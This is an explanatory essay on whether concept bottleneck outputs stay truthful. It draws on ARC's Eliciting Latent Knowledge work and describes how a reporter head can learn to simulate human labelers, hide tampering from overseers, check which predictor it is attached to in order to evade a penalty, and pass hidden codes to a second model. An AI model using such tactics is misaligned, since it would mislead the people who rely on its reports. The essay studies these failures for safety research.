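# Do named concept outputs stay truthful as optimization pressure increases?

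## What is a named concept output, and what would make it truthful?

A named concept output, or concept score, is a number inside a neural network that has a human-readable name, such as "bone spur" or "tumour present". Its designers intend it to show whether, or how strongly, the named thing is present in the input. In most neural networks, the values computed between the input and the answer have no names, so a doctor who doubts the answer has nothing to check. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make neural networks understandable to people, build concept outputs to give users something they can check.

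People choose the score's name, however. Training only adjusts the network's weights until a penalty, called the loss, is low, and a score can have a low loss without meaning what its name suggests. Researchers worry most about two failures. The part of the network that computes the score may learn to reproduce what human labelers would say, including their mistakes, instead of what is true. Training on the final task may also add information to the score that is unrelated to its name. Both failures could get worse as training becomes stronger.

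### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. Versions for recognising faces and identifying animals existed by 2009, but ordinary end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea for deep networks and gave it its current name.

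One of their tasks was to grade arthritis from 36,369 knee X-ray records of 4,172 patients. The concept head g, an image-recognition network, takes an X-ray x and outputs ten numbers, ĉ = g(x). Each number is named after a feature that radiologists assess, such as narrowing of the joint space on the inner side of the knee or bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone. The label predictor f, a small three-layer network, takes the ten numbers and estimates the arthritis grade on a four-step scale, ŷ = f(ĉ). It never receives the image, so a radiologist who thinks that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the picture can overwrite that one number and see how the estimated grade changes. This is called an intervention, and it also tests how the label predictor uses the score.

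In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sparrow. The concept head misses the bird's striped chest, so the label predictor gives the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the prediction becomes correct. They also tested whether seeing the concepts helps people. On emails that a model had misclassified as legitimate or fraudulent, participants who saw its concept outputs were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for participants who saw only its classification. The two groups did not differ significantly across all the emails, so the benefit was in catching the model's errors.

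The method has spread quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on it, 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers work only with images. Some language models now have concept layers too, and there the link between a concept's name and its number can be even looser. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), no term in that system's training directly ties a concept's internal vector to the words that express the concept.

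### Three ways to train it

Every training example consists of an input x, the correct final answer y and a list c of concept labels. The labels come from a labeler, such as a radiologist or a paid crowdworker, or, in many recent systems, from a pretrained language or vision model. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns that concepts labeled by such a model may inherit its mistakes about what words mean. The concept loss measures how far the scores ĉ are from the labels c, and the task loss measures how far the final answer ŷ is from y.

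Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two. In independent training, engineers fit the concept head to the concept labels and, separately, fit the label predictor to map the labelers' own c to y. The two halves meet only when the model goes into use. In sequential training, engineers fit the concept head first, freeze it, and then fit the label predictor to the scores that the frozen head produces. In joint training, they fit both halves at once by minimising a weighted sum:

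λ × concept loss(g(x), c) + task loss(f(g(x)), y)

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes departures from the concept labels. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows very large. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, with nothing in training to tie its middle layer to the concept names.

Of the three training regimes, only joint training lets the task loss change the concept head. Suppose raising the "bone spur" score on one X-ray would increase the concept loss by 0.02 and reduce the task loss by 0.01. If the concept loss has a weight of λ = 1, the total loss would rise, so training leaves the score where it is. With λ = 0.01, the weighted concept loss would rise by only 0.0002 and the total would fall, so training raises the score whether or not the knee has a spur. The right λ depends on the task. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for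 the knees and λ = 0.01 for a second task, identifying birds, where the scores still matched their labels on about 97% of readings. On the knees, λ = 0.01 produced scores so far from the labels that replacing them with the labeled values slightly increased the error in the grade. According to Knab and colleagues, practitioners have not settled on any of the three regimes.

A concept score can be hard or soft. A hard score is 0 or 1. A soft score is graded, usually a probability between 0 and 1, and engineers can convert it to a hard score by applying a cut-off such as 0.5. Some models pass on the logit, the unbounded number from which the network computes the probability. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed use soft scores, partly because gradual adjustment works better on smooth quantities. Soft scores can also express doubt. However, scores of 0.71 and 0.98 both count as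 "spur present", but a label predictor can treat them differently, and the difference can carry information about something else. Researchers call this extra information leakage. It can also arise under sequential training, because a label predictor can exploit any pattern in a frozen head's soft scores. Researchers disagree about whether hard scores eliminate leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat a model with hard scores and independent training as free of leakage by definition, whereas *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that leakage may persist in any form of score.

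### What "truthful" can mean

Calling a concept score truthful can mean that it agrees with the labeler, that it agrees with the facts, or that it carries only the information its name covers, so the label predictor can't use it for anything else.

A made-up case separates them. Of 100 knees, 40 have a bone spur. A radiologist labels all 100, records 30 spurs and overlooks the 10 smallest. Four concept heads then score the same X-rays:

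| Concept head | Agrees with the labeler | Agrees with the fact | Carries only spur information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outputs 1 for the 30 recorded spurs, 0 otherwise | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | yes |
| B: outputs 1 for all 40 spurs, 0 otherwise | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 | yes |
| C: with a spur, outputs 0.9 if the joint space is narrow and 0.6 if not; without a spur, 0.4 if narrow and 0.1 if not | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 | no |
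| D: starts from the fact and flips one reading in five at random | about 74 of 100 | about 80 of 100 | yes |

Head A scores perfectly on the concept loss but is wrong about ten patients, while training penalises Head B for being right about every patient. Head D is inaccurate, but its errors give the label predictor no information about the rest of the knee. Head C is right about every spur after rounding, but each unrounded score also reveals the state of the joint space, and a label predictor trained on these scores will use that information. If a radiologist then confirms a spur by changing 0.6 to 1, the predicted grade may rise as though the joint space had narrowed.

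Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case like Head C. A model recommends cancer treatment based on concepts that a local biopsy can show, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this, so joint training may store that information in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

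Labels can also differ from the facts in the data that the field relies on. In the knee study, radiologists assessed most of the features only in patients who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some point. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A concept head that outputs zero for one of those other patients' knees matches its label whether or not the knee has a small spur. When radiologists did assess these features, a single reader usually decided the label, while the arthritis grade had two readers and a procedure for settling disagreements.

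The bird task shows the same gap on a larger scale. It uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, in which crowdworkers without expert knowledge of birds marked attributes such as wing colour. Because the marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow was labelled that way. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-wide labels with the original marks and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. A concept head that reproduced the original marks exactly would therefore match only about 82% of the training labels. Koh and colleagues' heads reached 97%, which suggests that they recognise the species and fill in its typical attributes, including those that the photograph does not show. However,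 the original marks may also be wrong, since each image was marked by only one crowdworker. The concept name may also refer to the bird rather than the photograph, in which case "has a striped tail" can be true even when the tail is out of the frame.

A score can also match the fact because of an accident of the data. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that a score named "has stripes" may depend on the background or on a texture that tends to accompany stripes. The score will be right as long as stripes and that other feature occur together.

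The usual measure, concept accuracy, misses most of this. It compares scores with labels, so it measures agreement with the labeler and is only as reliable as the labels. It can also miss surplus information entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a synthetic image task, and both reached a concept accuracy of 100%. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true values, one model's final answers were as accurate as true concepts allow, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that level.

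"Carries only what its name covers" is also hard to define precisely, because researchers measure leakage against the label, not the name. In the bird data, each species has its own combination of labels, so scores that perfectly match the labels also identify the species, yet by the usual measure nothing has leaked. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) questions the ideal itself in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that some surplus information is necessary and can be benign when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

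In a related account from philosophy of mind, given in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong about it. Concept accuracy leaves out the second condition, that the system uses the information. A "bone spur" score may track spurs well even if the label predictor uses the score mainly for other information it carries.

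### Where optimization pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a system towards a better score on some measure. For a concept output, this pressure comes from several sources, which put different properties at risk.

Increasing the weight of the task loss, which in joint training means lowering λ, mainly affects surplus information. Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect on a network that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. When they trained the network on the concept labels alone, a simple classifier could recover the bird's species from the scores 43% of the time. Adding the task loss raised this to 55% and lowered agreement with the concept labels from 90.4% to 70.6%. Raising λ reduces surplus information, though Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off above zero. Raising λ also doesn't correct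 labelers' mistakes. A heavier concept loss pulls the head harder towards all the labels, including the wrong ones, and in the made-up case it favours head A over head B.

Pressure also arises when a reward or a search uses the score itself. For example, a search might generate a thousand computer programs and keep the one with the highest "secure" score. If the labelers habitually overlooked one kind of flaw, programs with that flaw keep their high scores, and the search won't filter them out. This pressure first affects the gap between the labelers' judgments and the facts. It can do so without changing any weights in the concept head, because it changes which inputs score highest. If the reward also trains the head, it acts as another task loss and can make the score carry extra information too.

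Greater model capability affects both failures. A weak concept head cannot predict which spurs a radiologist will overlook, but a strong one may learn to, and can then lower its concept loss by not reporting them either. It then becomes a human simulator, a head that outputs what a human would conclude from the evidence the human can see. A stronger head is also better at finding spurs, so capability alone does not determine whether it will report all the spurs it finds or only those a radiologist would notice.

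The bird audit hints that concept scores can match their labels better while also carrying more surplus information. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced the patch-based network with one that takes in the whole image, still without any task loss, agreement with the concept labels rose from 90.4% to 95.8%, and the rate at which the species could be recovered from the scores rose from 43% to 72%. The rate was only about 37% for classifiers given the crowdworkers' marks for each photograph. However, the two networks differ in more than their field of view, and labels that are identical across a species favour any head that can recognise the species.

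## Does a concept head learn what is true or what labelers would say?

A labeler's mistake matters most when the network already has the information to avoid it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a network to report what it knows in cases that its human trainers cannot judge. They use "knows" to mean, roughly, that something in the network's computation tracks a fact and that this tracking helps the network do its job. They wrote about systems that answer questions, but the same problem arises for a concept head.

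### The vault and the reporter

ARC's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and the building has so many sensors and mechanisms that its owner needs an AI system to operate them. The core of the system is a network called the predictor, which takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would show next. A search procedure tests many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

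Some sequences produce a good video without protecting the diamond. One might let a thief swap it for a fake, and another might make the camera show a false picture. The search ranks these as highly as sequences that keep the diamond safe, because the ratings depend only on the video. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough sequence might defeat those too.

Yet if the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because the thief will tamper with the camera, it must have computed something about the tampering. ARC therefore considers adding a second output, or head, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer correctly in scenes they cannot judge.

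A concept head trained on human labels has the same structure as ARC's reporter. Both learn from people's answers and compute their own from a network's internal values. In the concept head's case, a scan replaces the video, and "tumour present" replaces the question about the diamond. ARC also considers a reporter that answers only one fixed question, which is effectively a concept head.

The parallel is imperfect in two ways. First, ARC assumes a predictor that already has a detailed model of the world, whereas a small concept head trained only on labels may contain no information that the labelers lack. The match is therefore closest when engineers add concept outputs to a large pretrained network. Second, ARC's reporter is a side branch that doesn't affect the predictor's output, but the final answer in a concept bottleneck model depends on the concept outputs.

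### Two ways to compute an answer

To see what a reporter might learn, ARC works through a test case in which both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and the variables with arrows into v are the parents of v. The net gives the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these gives the probability of a complete state of the world:

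P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the variables that someone has observed and working out the probabilities of the rest.

The two nets use different variables to describe the world. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is what occupies that point.

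The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, then infers everything else, including the rest of the video. In the human net, the labeler fixes the whole video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads the answer from the variables the question is about.

A direct translator fills in each variable of the human net by applying a function to the predictor's variables after the predictor has finished its inference. For the diamond's location, it searches the points in space for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. It then reads off the answer as the labeler would. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including its predicted ending, from the predictor and repeats the labeler's inference from those.

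The simulator and the translator can give very different answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the labeler thinks that a thief has a 10% chance of taking the diamond and that, independently, the listed actions have a 1% chance of putting a false picture on the camera. The video shows a diamond, which happens if the diamond is there (probability 0.9) or if it is gone and the picture is false (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The labeler concludes that the diamond is there with probability 0.9 / 0.901, or 99.9%, and the simulator outputs that number. But the predictor's net also covers the camera's memory, and based on this it assigns a 100% chance to the actions producing a false picture and a 98% chance to the thief succeeding. A picture that is certain to be false is no evidence that the diamond is there, so the translator outputs 2%.

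In an easier scene, where the video shows an empty pedestal and nobody has touched the camera, both reporters output a number near zero. They agree wherever the labeler's evidence is good enough. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes a thief who puts up a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, faster at each attempt. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine attempts, and both reporters indicate that the diamond is gone. At the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answer barely changes, while the simulator's flips to "safe".

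The simulator can answer wrongly without intending to deceive. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, it fails because it reasons on its own instead of reading the predictor, so it cannot answer questions that are too hard for people. By contrast, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) trains models to withhold answers they know when the overseer seems not to know them, as test cases for methods of extracting those answers.

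A direct translator can still be wrong, because it reports the network's picture of the world, which may contain errors. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish honesty, giving one's best guess, from truthfulness, giving the true answer. A football referee who trusts a 99% accurate linesman is honest but not truthful when the linesman is wrong. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a system that is capable enough and has enough information.

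### What training on labels estimates

Whether training produces a translator or a simulator depends first on what the concept loss rewards. The usual concept loss is cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no label c and a score q between 0 and 1, it equals −log q when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − q) when the label is "no". Take all the scans that share some appearance x, and let p be the fraction that labelers mark "yes", so p = P(c = 1 | x). The average loss on these scans is

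L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Its slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. The score with the lowest loss is therefore the probability that a labeler would say "yes". The fact itself, t, appears nowhere in this calculation. It affects the score only through the labeler:

P(c = 1 | x) = P(t = 1 | x) × P(c = 1 | t = 1, x) + P(t = 0 | x) × P(c = 1 | t = 0, x)

If labelers are always right, the right-hand side reduces to P(t = 1 | x), the probability of the fact. If they mislabel a random tenth of scans, regardless of what the scans show, it becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × P(t = 1 | x). This score is pulled toward 0.5, but it is still above 0.5 exactly when the fact is more likely than not. If labelers always miss one kind of tumour, the best score for scans of that kind is zero, however clearly the network detects the tumour. Training pushes scores toward these values but only approximates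 them, because data is limited.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest scans, of which 200 contain a tumour. Labelers read 960 scans correctly. In the other 40, the tumour lies partly behind a rib, and they mark the scan as clear. A translator that detects every tumour outputs "present" on all 200, while a simulator outputs "present" only on the 160 that the labelers found. If each head assigns 99% probability to every answer it gives, the log loss is about 0.01 for an answer that matches the label and about 4.6 for one that doesn't (using natural logarithms).

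| | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched | 960 | 1,000 |
| Facts matched | 1,000 | 960 |
| Average concept loss | 0.194 | 0.010 |

The translator's loss is about 19 times the simulator's, and the difference comes entirely from the 40 patients the translator gets right. Lowering the translator's confidence to 96% for every patient would only reduce its loss to 0.168.

The result depends on the mistakes having a pattern. If the 40 errors fell at random across all 1,000 scans, nothing in a new scan would show whether labelers would mislabel it. The best strategy on new scans would then be to predict the true answer with 96% confidence, and a simulator could do no better than a translator. The errors in the species-wide bird labels do have a pattern, which a head can learn by recognising the species.

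Now suppose the labelers read all 1,000 scans correctly. The translator and the simulator both match every label, so they have the same loss. Adding more scans that the labelers read correctly would not change this. The two heads still differ on scans outside the training set that labelers would misread. The inductive bias of the training procedure, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, determines which head training produces.

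Christiano and colleagues treat this tie as the more fundamental obstacle. They see many promising ways to reduce or tolerate labeling errors, and argue that a training method that actually favors the translator would still work despite a small number of errors. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put more weight on the errors.

Friedl and colleagues proved both halves of the argument as theorems. They call an evaluator's mistakes learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. When such mistakes occur in training, every system that earns the highest possible reward gives the evaluator's most likely answer in those cases instead of its own best guess at the truth. When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the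 evaluator, provided the training method doesn't favor some systems over others when all perform perfectly in training.

That proviso limits what the second theorem shows about real networks. Ordinary training has an inductive bias, and the theorem does not establish its direction. The proofs also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they avoid the difficulty of translating between two different nets. Researchers still regard the problem as open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that must state its reasoning about hidden variables in plain language, but acknowledges that this does not fully resolve the problem.

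### Why greater capability cuts both ways

A more capable network usually has more accurate information to report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models get better with scale at estimating whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal values can indicate whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. Greater capability also makes a network better at predicting people. A predictor that has learned about a world with people in it already contains some model of how they think. ARC considers it almost inevitable that a reporter would reuse that model if engineers trained the reporter and predictor together.

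The scans show how better perception can make a score less accurate. Suppose one network detects all 200 tumours but not whether a rib is in the way. Labelers marked 160 of the 200, so the network minimizes its loss by giving every tumour a score of 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all 1,000 patients correctly. A more capable network also detects the ribs, so it minimizes its loss by giving a score of 1 to the 160 tumours that labelers found and 0 to the 40 they missed. Its average loss is zero instead of 0.10, but it classifies only 960 patients correctly.

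A weaker network that cannot detect tumours behind ribs would also match every label. Its concept accuracy would be perfect, the same as that of the network that detects the tumours but reports them as absent. Concept accuracy therefore cannot show whether a network contains hidden information to extract.

Greater capability may also make translation more complex. ARC illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In ARC's version, people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and explain the changing counts by imagining objects that drift or flicker. The predictor tracks every cell. To report where an object is, a translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. A simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and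 those grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can become the shorter program, and a training method that favors simple solutions would then produce it.

### Would training find the translator anyway?

There is a reasonable case for expecting a concept head to learn what is true. The predictor has to form an understanding of the scene anyway, so Christiano and colleagues grant that the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into human terms. Translating may only require looking up a result, whereas simulating a labeler requires carrying out a whole human inference. The translation may be especially short for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote and their internal concepts may already be close to human ones.

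ARC requires a training method to work even if the predictor happens to reason with a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is", and does not claim that the simulator is the likelier outcome. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes the aim as finding methods for which no one can tell a plausible story of severe failure. Finding such a story is often quicker than learning how a method behaves in practice. ARC also fears that a method could work on human-level systems but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to replace it.

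By this standard, one coherent counterexample is enough to show that a method offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real concept heads become simulators. ARC found a counterexample to each proposal it examined for favouring the translator, though Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

The mere possibility that a concept head simulates its labelers matters mainly when the labels are perfect. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, the loss favours the simulator, and more strongly with each additional mistake. An inductive bias towards translation might outweigh one such mistake in 100,000 labels, but 40 in 1,000 would be much harder to overcome. Experiments are needed to determine how much trained networks copy their labelers' mistakes.

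### When the argument does not apply

Some concepts are about people's judgments. If a score is named "most readers would find this rude", it is true when it matches what readers would say, so a perfect simulator of readers is also truthful. ARC limits its problem to questions with a definite answer that would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. "Tumour present" usually qualifies, but "suspicious appearance" may not.

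The argument also changes when the labels come from a later check of the facts. Suppose the hospital follows all 1,000 patients until it learns who had a tumour, and uses those results as labels. The best score is then the probability of a tumour given the scan. The losses in the table swap, because the simulator of the original labelers is now wrong about 40 labels and the translator is wrong about none. Friedl and colleagues make the same point with their referee. If an infallible video review rewards every correct call, the referee does best by always giving an honest best guess.

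Such checks help only if they cover the cases that labelers misread. Doctors usually take a biopsy when someone already suspects a tumour, so the 40 patients whose scans look clear may never have a biopsy. If the hospital leaves them out of the training set, the two heads tie again. If it records them as "no tumour", training favours the simulator. Checking a random sample of the scans that look clear would reveal the problem, but it would require many unnecessary tests.

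In a concept bottleneck model, the final answer can also act as a partial check on the concept scores. Suppose the model must predict which patients will have advanced cancer within five years, and the hospital knows each patient's outcome. The 40 missed tumours make advanced cancer more likely, so in joint training, a higher tumour score on those scans would reduce the task loss, though it would increase the concept loss. ARC's reporter gets no such correction, because no other output depends on it. The bottleneck model's correction is unreliable, however, because the network could reduce the task loss just as well by storing the missing information in a different concept's score.

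## Can training be arranged to favour the truth over the labelers' answer?

Engineers who want a direct translator can improve the labels so that a human simulator no longer matches all of them. They can also add a penalty that is larger for simulators than for translators. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried both approaches, treating the work as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible world where the method still produces a simulator. The breaker always found one, though some were much more far-fetched than others.

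### Better-informed labelers

People watching the SmartVault's camera may miss tampering, but whoever planned it knows about it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, while an observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the label wrong, while a translator gets it right. A hospital could do something similar by adding artificial tumours to clear scans where radiologists tend to miss them.

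However, the reporter might instead simulate a more careful observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It would then match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants could teach the labelers some of that physics. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor, and ordinary training may acquire knowledge with fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one to explain why they fold that way. Some entrants in ARC's 2022 prize contest suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judgments, hoping that the network would extrapolate to the truth. ARC replied that the network might extrapolate only to a judge somewhat more careful than the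 best labeler.

Reducing labeling mistakes still helps. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. If a critic pointed to the rib in a chest scan, the radiologist might leave the scan unlabeled instead of marking it clear. Training would then no longer reward the simulator for copying that mistake.

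Still, according to the theorem by Friedl and colleagues on training methods that have no bias of their own, even perfect labels cannot guarantee honesty when training depends only on a system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues contrast such training with auctions, whose rules can make it profitable for bidders to reveal what an item is worth to them. An auction rewards the bidder immediately, whereas a reporter must keep answering honestly after training, when nobody is rewarding it. ARC had already suspected in its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), that better data would not be enough and that the loss would also have to depend on the network's internal structure, an option the theorem leaves open.

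### Penalties on size and computing time

A penalty on internal structure changes what training minimises to

answer loss + μ × penalty

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, even a tiny difference in penalty decides between the translator and the simulator. With the hospital's 40 mislabeled scans in 1,000, the difference has to outweigh the translator's extra loss of 0.184. With one mislabeled scan in 100,000, the extra loss would be only about 0.00005, so a translator whose weighted penalty was lower by 0.001 would win.

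One option is to penalise complexity. Common techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, already do this roughly. A complexity penalty favours the translator only while its rules for finding concepts inside the predictor are shorter than a model of the labeler's reasoning. The rules can become longer than that model when the predictor describes the world in much finer detail than people do, as in the Game of Life example, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on their length.

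Penalizing computing time is more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. Yet looking things up in a predictor with ten trillion variables could also be slow, and the labeler's reasoning might be quick to imitate. The penalty would work if the training questions were hard to answer from the evidence but easy to look up in the predictor. Very hard questions are not enough. For example, the predictor probably can't read an encrypted message either, so a translator asked what the message says would gain nothing from the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would give translators a large enough advantage, and they left the search for one to further research.

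Another proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator works with only one predictor and produces nonsense with any other, whereas a simulator needs only the video, so it can work with many. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it isn't. This check takes little computation when a few short rules describe the whole predictor, as they might for a simulation of physics.

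Many concept heads are so small that they already limit both complexity and computing time. This doesn't help if the main network has computed what a person would conclude, because even a very small head can then read off that conclusion.

### Reading from an earlier layer

The predictor computes the video last, after the events that lead up to it. A translator needs only those events, whereas a simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read, then penalizing it for all the computation that produced them as well as its own. They compare this to attaching a head at every layer of a network and preferring heads on earlier layers. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips after the thief has left. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A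 simulator has to wait until the predictor computes the rip, because the rip is how people would find out about the theft.

This fails if the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a thief might first make the camera show a safe diamond forever, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This shortcut never produces a wrong answer on training examples that people judge correctly.

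The same could happen with chest scans. An early layer might detect a rib, and a much later layer might detect the faint tumour behind it. A head on the early layer could then learn when radiologists tend to mark scans as clear, without any information about the tumour.

Some contest entrants proposed compressing the predictor's internal values, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the video. They reasoned that without the video, a reporter would struggle to simulate a person watching it. The Alignment Research Center replied that the most compact summary might contain only the labeler's conclusions, because it could drop everything people have no concept for. The center was unsure whether a network could feasibly compute such a summary, and it expected real compression to mix translation with simulation. Forcing a network's information through a few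 named concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that the concept outputs are truthful.

### Checking answers against one another

A simulator's answers may each look reasonable but form a strange pattern together. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the SmartVault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera to hide the theft. Some plans involve repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people see no significance in it.

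Under these plans, about half of the predicted videos show a safe diamond. A translator attributes nearly all of them to tampering. A simulator treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, so on average it gives each a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both together, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A person comparing answers across many plans could notice this pattern and penalise it.

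A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to remove such patterns. It would have to identify where people's beliefs about the world are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the labeler's might be enough. This would take little computation compared with reading a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call their own counterargument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may well give honest answers a large computational advantage.

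Sam Marks's contest entry used another kind of consistency. It proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal values barely change. This would catch a simulator that switches to "safe" when the thief puts up a screen between one camera frame and the next. But the Alignment Research Center pointed out that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" would then be a small internal change that reverses the truth, and the translator would be penalised for correctly changing its answer.

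Abram Demski's proposal resembles an intervention in a concept bottleneck model. Engineers make the smallest change to the predictor's internal values that reverses one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. In ARC's counterexample, the change acts as a code that causes the reporter to simulate a person who has been told that the diamond is gone. Its other answers then make sense to people, but they still come from a simulation of human reasoning.

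### Rewarding answers that help a second model

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to ideas that survived every counterexample it had listed. The largest group of prize-winners proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second model. Their idea builds on a simpler one, in which engineers might reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal values, because a translator's answers can differ even when the predicted video is the same. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using those values as a source of random numbers. If a labeler would be 90% sure of "yes", the simulator would output "yes" at random 90% of the time.

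The prize-winners added a second model that has to use the reporter's answers, since random answers would be of little use to it. Most often, this model predicts the predictor's internal values from those answers. In other versions, it predicts future observations or defends the sensors against tampering. The reporter gets more reward when the second model does better. A translator should earn a high reward because its answers summarise what the predictor has worked out. The proposal is most plausible when the second model has too little computing power to decode scrambled answers.

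A jointly trained concept bottleneck model has nearly the same structure. The concept head corresponds to the reporter, the label predictor to the second model, and the task loss to the reward. Anyone who expects the final task to make concept scores more truthful is relying on a version of this proposal.

The simplest problem is that the reporter and the second model can develop a code. The reporter can vary the wording of an answer without changing its meaning, just as a concept head can output either 0.71 or 0.98 for "present". It can also give arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot settle, because no label contradicts those answers.

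A code can carry more information than the true answers. Suppose a concept head answers eight independent yes-or-no questions that labelers have left blank, and the true answer to each is "yes" on 1% of scans. Because the true answers are nearly always "no", the eight carry only about 0.65 bits of information per scan. A head that uses its answers as a code, regardless of what the questions mean, can use all 256 combinations equally often and send 8 bits. If the second model needs more information than the true answers provide, the code earns a higher reward. A code can send more than the true answers unless they are as unpredictable as coin tosses. ARC considers such channels "essentially always available", and it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that these channels defeated.

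Entrants proposed two main repairs. One leaves less room for a code by removing variations in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, as hard concept scores do. The other requires answers to fit together, so that the reporter cannot make up each one separately. Both make a code much harder to compute.

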